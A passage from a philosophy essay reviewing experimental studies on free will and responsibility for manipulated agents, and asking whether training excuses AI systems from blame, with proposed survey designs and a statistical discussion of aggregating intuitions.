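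The assumption about who fails the check is plausible, since Samuel Murray and colleagues found that people who read indeterminism into a deterministic story rate the agent's free will higher. But keeping these people in the analysis is not clearly better, because they are judging an agent they think could have done otherwise. In the 20-country survey, 31 per cent of those who read about Bill failed the check, compared with about one in eight of those who read about Martin. Hannikainen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with everyone included, and participants still rated Martin reliably higher on freedom and responsibility.

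Checks that come before the story are safer, because the story cannot affect who fails them. Figdor and Phelan used such checks, but excluding people still changed a result. Ratings of responsibility depended slightly on whether scientists could predict our behaviour among all 229 participants, but not among the 147 who passed. Either careless readers had produced the difference by chance, or the smaller sample was too small to detect a real one.

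### What other teams have found again

Several findings about manipulated agents have support from more than one research team, but some of those most useful for the philosophical argument do not.

| Finding | First team | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Z's scheme makes Bill seem less free and responsible | Sripada | Björnsson; Cova |
| Average ratings fall below the midpoint only when a manipulator directly implants the motive | Feltz | Murray and Lombrozo |
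| A third party's intention somewhat reduces blame | Phillips and Shaw | Murray and Lombrozo |
| Most readers excuse Sally after psychologists change her values | Taylor and Maranges | none known |
| People excuse Katie more when only she is determined | Latham and Tierney | none known |
| Most readers blame an agent whom a goddess designed | Cova | none known |
| An infection excuses as much as a manipulator | Björnsson | none known |

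Cova repeated Sripada's study with the original text and got almost the same percentages, so chance is an unlikely explanation of the original result. Murray and Lombrozo wrote new stories, so the effects they share with Feltz and with Phillips and Shaw do not depend on the details of one plot. A single team designed all three experiments on the case of Sally. Because that story led the largest share of readers to excuse the agent, a second team's result would matter more for Pereboom's first premise than another study of Dr. Z.

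Studies on machines have been independently repeated less often. The evidence that people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing in a trolley problem comes mainly from Malle and Scheutz's group. The average effect they found is so small that an experiment needs roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The fertiliser story experiments also come from a single team, and the teams that studied self-driving car crashes disagree. Two teams have found that people attribute more free will to machines described as conscious, though the second team found a much smaller effect. Carro and Lagnado's finding that an explicit order excuses an AI more than a human comes from one set of experiments.

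Even an exact repeat of a study on machines may not test the same thing. Readers who have used chatbots may take "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" to mean a machine that understands far more than readers in 2015 imagined. If a new team gets a different result, the original may have been a fluke, or people's ideas about robots may have changed. A human version of the story helps to separate these possibilities. If ratings of the human stay the same while ratings of the robot change, a general change in the participants is a less likely explanation.

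Researchers can also describe what the machine can do instead of relying on the word "robot", as Kneer and Stuart did with their three fertiliser robots. But participants may not believe the description, and many of the students who read that robots really feel emotions apparently did not. Removing these participants would bring back the problem with exclusions, because people who do not believe that a machine understands or feels are probably also the least willing to blame it.

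## How much can intuitions about trained AI prove?

Even if surveys showed beyond doubt that most people excuse trained machines, they would not settle whether training is an excuse. Philosophers who argue that it is take their main premises from stories about people and other imaginary agents, not from facts about machines.

### From a brainwashed philosopher to a robot

People who argue against robot responsibility usually point to a capacity that robots lack, such as the ability to suffer or to reflect on their own desires. Roboticists reply that they can build it into the next model. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by supposing that a robot is conscious, has emotions, examines its values and adopts those it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because of how it came to have these capacities.

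They rely on a story by Alfred Mele about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has worked out over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete. Beth now loves the long hours and, like Ann, endorses her values when she reflects on them. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and that Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

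Put in steps and applied to trained AI, the argument is as follows:

1. A trained AI could have every mental capacity that responsibility requires.
2. Beth is not autonomous, although her mind is relevantly like Ann's, and Ann is autonomous.
3. Autonomy therefore depends on history. Agents are not responsible for acts that come from attitudes which something else forced on them and which they cannot give up.
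4. This is true even of an agent that had no earlier attitudes for the new ones to replace.
5. A trained AI's basic aims come from its developers, and it cannot give them up.
6. A trained AI is therefore not responsible for acts that come from those aims.

Steps 2 and 4 rest on intuitions about cases. Step 1 is an assumption for the sake of argument, step 3 generalises from Beth's case, and step 5 is a claim about machines.

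Step 4 is necessary because a newly built robot has no earlier character, so Mele's strict conditions do not excuse it. Hakli and Mäkelä use another passage, from Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, in which a devil creates an agent with certain attitudes already fixed. The agent has no capacities for controlling its mental life at that point, so the devil does not bypass any, but Mele still counts the attitudes as compelled.

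Pereboom extends his conclusion about manipulated agents to everybody, but Hakli and Mäkelä need manipulated agents to differ from ordinary people. Otherwise, whatever excuses the robot would excuse us too, since genes and upbringing also shape us. They answer that the kind of determination matters. The son of a tyrannical soldier may absorb his father's values and become a mercenary, then grow uneasy, go through a crisis and become a peace activist. He can give up the values his father instilled in him, and Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do the same.

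This doubt is hard to reconcile with what they have granted. If the robot can examine its values and adopt the best-supported ones, it should be able to drop some of those it started with. They reply that something must always remain, because a robot without any objective would do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward that its designers have defined. But a human infant also needs drives it did not choose before it can learn anything. Moreover, the reward is part of the training procedure. When training stops, the system acts on the dispositions it has acquired, and whether any of these is an aim it cannot abandon is a separate question.

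### When would design be an excuse?

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument and also asks whether humans and robots could form groups that are responsible together. The thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* uses the name "Design Hypothesis" for the argument's general claim that design always deprives an agent of the autonomy that responsibility requires. It rejects this hypothesis but defends a weaker one, that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if the "causal source" of the action is what another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor on which the action depends most reliably as other circumstances vary. On this test, the causal source of Ernie's action is Diana, who built his zygote to bring it about.

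Under the thesis, even the most complex machine learning systems count as designed, so most artificial agents would lack autonomy. An exception would be an agent whose actions came from a natural process such as evolution. Hakli and Mäkelä would not make this exception, because they think compulsion need not come from an agent. By contrast, Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility.

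Vignette studies cannot establish the causal source of a trained system's behaviour. Developers' choices look like the source if developers with different aims would have produced systems that behave differently, but matter less if almost any developer using the same data would have ended up with the same behaviour. An experimenter can stipulate either case in a story, but only research on the systems can show which is true of them.

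Surveys support the step about Beth, whose values were replaced, better than the step about the devil's creature, whose values were present from the start. Beth resembles Sally, whom most readers excused. The devil's creature is more like the version of Bill whom a goddess designed, and most readers held him responsible for the murder. An argument about trained AI needs the step about values present from the start, which has less support from ordinary judgments.

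Defenders can fairly object that Cova didn't say whether Bill could give up his murderous values, so readers who assumed he could were not judging Mele's case. But this objection leaves step 4 without survey support.

Hakli and Mäkelä describe the view that robots are not moral agents as a common and firm intuition, but they add that intuitions "do not carry much evidential weight" and offer their argument as a diagnosis of this one. The diagnosis rests on the verdict that Beth is not autonomous, which is also an intuition about a case. Their argument therefore has little support unless intuitions carry more weight than Hakli and Mäkelä allow, and in that case they also need to answer the judgments of people who blame the designed Bill.

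### Do ordinary judgments settle what responsibility is?

One reason to give ordinary judgments authority is that responsibility is an ordinary concept. According to Björnsson, the early surveys by Nahmias and colleagues were partly a response to philosophers who claimed to have common sense on their side and concluded that the burden of proof was on their opponents. Cova argues that the notion of moral responsibility comes from attitudes and practices older than philosophy, so he can't see why expert philosophers should have better access to the truth about it.

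However, people can use a concept competently without knowing everything that follows from it. They can count, for example, without being able to say whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. Björnsson notes that students in classes on free will often confuse determinism with fatalism. They also confuse whether wrongdoers deserve blame with whether there might still be reasons to blame them.

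Defenders of ordinary judgment can concede the confusions if they adopt a theory by Laura and François Schroeter, which Björnsson discusses. On this theory, people with very different ideas of responsibility can still be talking about the same thing, because each means to continue a shared tradition of thinking and talking about it. What the word refers to depends on which interpretation makes best sense of the whole tradition. Ordinary users have access to the relevant evidence because they belong to the tradition, but most of them could still be wrong about a particular case.

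If this is right, ordinary judgments should carry less weight for machines than for people. The tradition has developed around human beings over a very long time. People have only recently begun to ask whether a trained system deserves blame, and their answers vary with the story and the wording, so an interpreter of the tradition has little settled usage about machines to work from. Surveys may show how the word is coming to be used, but that would not show that a machine satisfies the concept we already have.

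### Are reflective judges better?

Mele doubts the significance of untrained people's judgments about complicated theoretical matters. He would rather ask "reflective agnostics", people who have thought hard about freedom and responsibility and remain undecided about compatibilism. He wants to avoid simple confusions and to exclude people who judge a case to protect their theory.

Cova replies that nobody has shown that experts' intuitions come from different psychological mechanisms than untrained people's. He suggests the mechanisms may be the same, citing Mele's own expectation that some agnostics would judge Ernie's good and bad acts differently, much as Cova's untrained readers did with Bill's. He adds that he is an expert and has never shared the intuition that Ernie lacks responsibility.

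These replies are weaker than they look. Cova compares survey results from one group with a prediction about another, and he surveyed no agnostics. Even if the two groups gave the same answers, they might do so for different reasons. An expert who has always found Ernie responsible is also not obviously one of the undecided judges Mele wants to consult. But Mele's proposal has a practical problem too, because there are few undecided judges and nobody has established that their verdicts agree.

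An informed judge of a case about a trained AI also has to know something about machines. Some participants in the robot studies refused to blame a robot on the grounds that it only follows its program. If they imagine that somebody wrote the harmful behaviour into a trained system as a rule, they misunderstand how it works. The mistake might not matter to Hakli and Mäkelä, who think that learning makes no difference as long as the designers supplied the basic objective. But a reader who excuses the machine because of this mistake hasn't judged the case Hakli and Mäkelä describe. Experimenters could explain training to half their participants and compare the two groups' answers, which would test part of Mele's idea without having to recruit undecided philosophers.

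### Can explaining an intuition discredit it?

Björnsson assesses judgments differently, by finding out what produces them. His idea that we blame agents whose motives seem important in explaining what happened is part of the Explanation Hypothesis, a theory he developed with Karl Persson.

Our interests affect which part of an explanation seems significant to us. Most people would say that a house burned down because lightning struck it. A fire engineer might mention the missing lightning rod, and a politician the fire brigade's poor funding, even if they all agree about the causes. On this theory, stories about determinism shift readers' attention in the same way, from a person's motives to the causes behind them.

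Björnsson thinks such shifts of perspective are side effects of a mechanism that tracks ordinary relations between people and outcomes, and he concludes that the incompatibilist intuitions they produce have no evidential weight. But he grants that the psychological explanation alone doesn't show that the perspective behind an intuition is mistaken. An incompatibilist can answer that the long view reveals something true about our motives that everyday explanations leave out. To rule this out, Björnsson needs a further argument about which perspective is legitimate, which he describes as complex and contentious.

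The same theory suggests a prediction about machines that no known study has tested. We are used to explaining a machine's failures by its design, as accident investigators do. Readers may therefore overlook a trained system's aims and focus on the people who built it, even if the story gives the system aims as sophisticated as a person's. If so, readers should blame the system more when a story emphasizes its aims. Carro and Lagnado's finding that people blame an AI more when it chooses the crime itself is consistent with this, but it has other explanations too.

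Even if the prediction were correct, it wouldn't discredit the intuition that trained machines are blameless. Someone who agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä would say we are right to focus on the makers rather than the machine, because the makers chose its basic aims. The explanation undercuts the intuition only for people who already think we should focus on the machine's own aims.

### One hundred and one judges

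Björnsson's argument from numbers relies on large samples to make up for weak individual judgments, which works only if people's errors are independent. If 101 people independently judge whether an agent is responsible, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 people, it will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

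Agreement among many people is no more reliable than one person's judgment if they all rely on the same clue. Björnsson imagines one person judging from inconclusive evidence while everybody else copies the answer. Participants in online surveys rarely copy one another, but they read the same story, process it in similar ways and have similar experience of blaming and excusing people.

Readers' errors can also be partly shared. Suppose one story in five contains a trap, such as a misleading phrase. Readers have a 35 per cent chance of being right about a story with a trap and a 60 per cent chance of being right about any other, so the average is still 55 per cent. The table shows how often the majority is right.

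| Number of judges | Independent errors | One clue shared by all | A trap in one story in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 55% | 78% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 55% | 80% |

In the last column, adding readers can never raise the figure above 80 per cent, because a story with a trap in it misleads most of its readers, however many there are. Adding stories with different wording would help more than adding readers of the same story.

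Besides independence, Björnsson requires that the question have a single correct answer, that people do better than chance on it, and that a clear majority favour one side. Questions about machines may not meet the single-answer condition, because a participant who wants to correct a robot and another who thinks it deserves to suffer are answering different questions on the same scale. Nobody knows whether people do better than chance either, because there is no list of correct answers about trained machines to check theirs against.

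Consulting professional philosophers instead of the public may improve each judgment, but the problem of shared error remains. Björnsson points out that if specialists in action theory were independent and even modestly reliable, the number of compatibilists among them would make compatibilism very likely to be true. He doesn't draw that conclusion, because specialists read the same arguments and fall into a few large groups with overlapping evidence.

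The majority answer can also mislead when people are more prone to one error than another. In an example of Björnsson's, half of all people would reject compatibilism even if it were true, but only a quarter would reject incompatibilism if it were true. Before the survey, incompatibilism is three times as likely as compatibilism. Then 58 out of 100 people give incompatibilist answers. This result is about 270 times more probable if compatibilism is true, because 58 is fairly close to the 50 incompatibilist answers expected if compatibilism is true and far below the 75 expected if incompatibilism is true. Combined with the initial odds of 3 to 1 against compatibilism, the result gives odds of about 90 to 1 in its favor, even though most people gave incompatibilist answers.

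Björnsson acknowledges that assigning such probabilities takes much philosophical work. But the example shows that a judgment supports a claim only to the extent that people would be less likely to make that judgment if the claim were false. Suppose that 70 per cent of people would excuse a trained machine if training were an excuse, and that 70 per cent would also do so if it were not, because they excuse almost any machine. A survey in which 70 per cent excuse the machine would then provide no evidence about whether training is an excuse.

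### The machine nobody designed

A two-by-two design that varies whether the agent is a human or a machine, and whether its history was engineered, can test whether people excuse a machine *because* of its training. The table gives invented responsibility ratings, from 1 to 7, for two such surveys.

| Agent in the story | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|
| Person whose values nobody chose | 6.0 | 6.0 |
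| Person whose values a manipulator chose | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Machine that nobody designed | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Machine whose developers trained its values | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In both surveys, readers on average deny that the trained machine is responsible. In Survey A, the designed history lowers the machine's rating by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the person, so readers excuse the machine mainly because it is a machine. In Survey B, the history lowers the machine's rating by 2.2 points, so readers treat training as an excuse, and a stronger one than manipulation is for a person.

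Most published studies compare only an ordinary person with an ordinary robot, and would get ratings of 6.0 and 2.8 in either survey. Adding the manipulated person does not help, because that rating is also the same in both. The surveys differ only in the rating of the machine that nobody designed, and no known experiment includes such a machine. Shepherd's story about Sal, a conscious robot, is some evidence that readers can attribute free will to a machine they know engineers built, but it also has no undesigned counterpart.

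Philosophers have already imagined machines without makers, or something close. Pereboom's spontaneously formed device has no designer, though in his argument it is the manipulator. An experimenter could write a story about machines that evolved on a distant planet and have the same abilities as the trained ones. This case would also separate two versions of the philosophical argument. On the account in *Artificial Moral Agency*, an evolved machine could be responsible, since no agent's action is the source of what it does. For Hakli and Mäkelä, it would have an excuse if it could not give up its basic aims, whether or not it had a maker.

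A control story about an evolved machine would be difficult to write, because readers might think of the machine as a living creature and hold it more responsible for that reason. The story would then have changed more than the machine's history. A simpler comparison would keep the developers and vary what they wanted. In one story they train a system to steal, and in the other they train it to manage accounts and it unexpectedly becomes disposed to steal. Any difference in readers' judgments would show that the developers' intention matters, but not whether training itself is an excuse, because both systems are trained.

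Readers may also understand the same description of determinism differently in the human and machine stories. Björnsson cites a 2019 study in which Thomas Nadelhoffer, David Rose and colleagues asked participants how likely an agent was to do something other than what the past and the laws of nature had fixed. Well over half of those who read about humans gave an answer above zero, which amounts to rejecting determinism. Participants who read about robots made this mistake less often. If experimenters describe both histories as deterministic, readers may therefore take the description more literally for the machine, and its rating could fall further for a reason unrelated to its makers. Asking all four groups the same question would at least reveal the problem.

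### An agent with no earlier self

Some explanations of leniency towards manipulated humans may also apply to trained machines. In Cova's murder story, deep self ratings fell even though the designed Bill had no earlier self, and ratings of a newly trained machine might fall too. They might also hardly change, because people who think machines have no deep self would give low ratings whatever the machine's history. Both predictions are inferences, since no known study has asked about a machine's deep self while varying how it acquired its values.

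Developers can retrain a system that is already in use, so in one respect a machine can have an earlier self. If a dependable bookkeeping assistant becomes a thief after its owners retrain it, its case is much closer to Sally's and Beth's than to that of the devil's creature. People who excuse Sally because she lost values of her own should be more lenient towards the retrained assistant than towards one trained to steal from the beginning. Under Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, both systems are excused if neither can give up its aims, but human cases suggest that people would treat them differently, so this would be worth testing.

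The two meanings of bypassing also lead to different expectations. If bypassing means that an agent's own thoughts make no difference to what it does, Cova's data show a small effect even when the agent has no earlier self. Readers rated the claim that Bill's decisions, wants and beliefs played no part in the murder on a scale from −3 to 3. They disagreed with it less strongly when Diane had designed him, certain of the outcome (−1.25), than when she had not designed him (−2.06). With a trained machine, people may accept that its internal processing controls its behaviour but deny that this processing amounts to wanting or deciding. Their answers to questions like Cova's would then reflect a view about machine minds, not a belief that the makers had bypassed them.

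If bypassing means going around an agent's capacity to assess its values, initial training cannot do it because the capacity doesn't yet exist. Mele makes the same point about the devil. Retraining could bypass the capacity if the system could already assess its values and its developers changed them without giving it reasons. A philosopher who excuses agents only when their capacities have been bypassed would have grounds to excuse some retrained systems, but would need something like Mele's idea of compelled attitudes to excuse a newly trained one.

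Finally, readers were more lenient towards Katie when she alone was in a determined position than when everyone was. Leniency towards a trained AI may likewise depend on whom readers compare it with. Latham and Tierney's finding suggests that training should excuse it little when readers compare it with other trained machines, but readers may be more lenient if they compare it with humans, among whom it is unusual. An experimenter could describe one assistant that its company secretly trained to favour theft, and a second whose whole product line received the same training. If people excused the first assistant more, part of their apparent sensitivity to training would be sensitivity to its being an exception.
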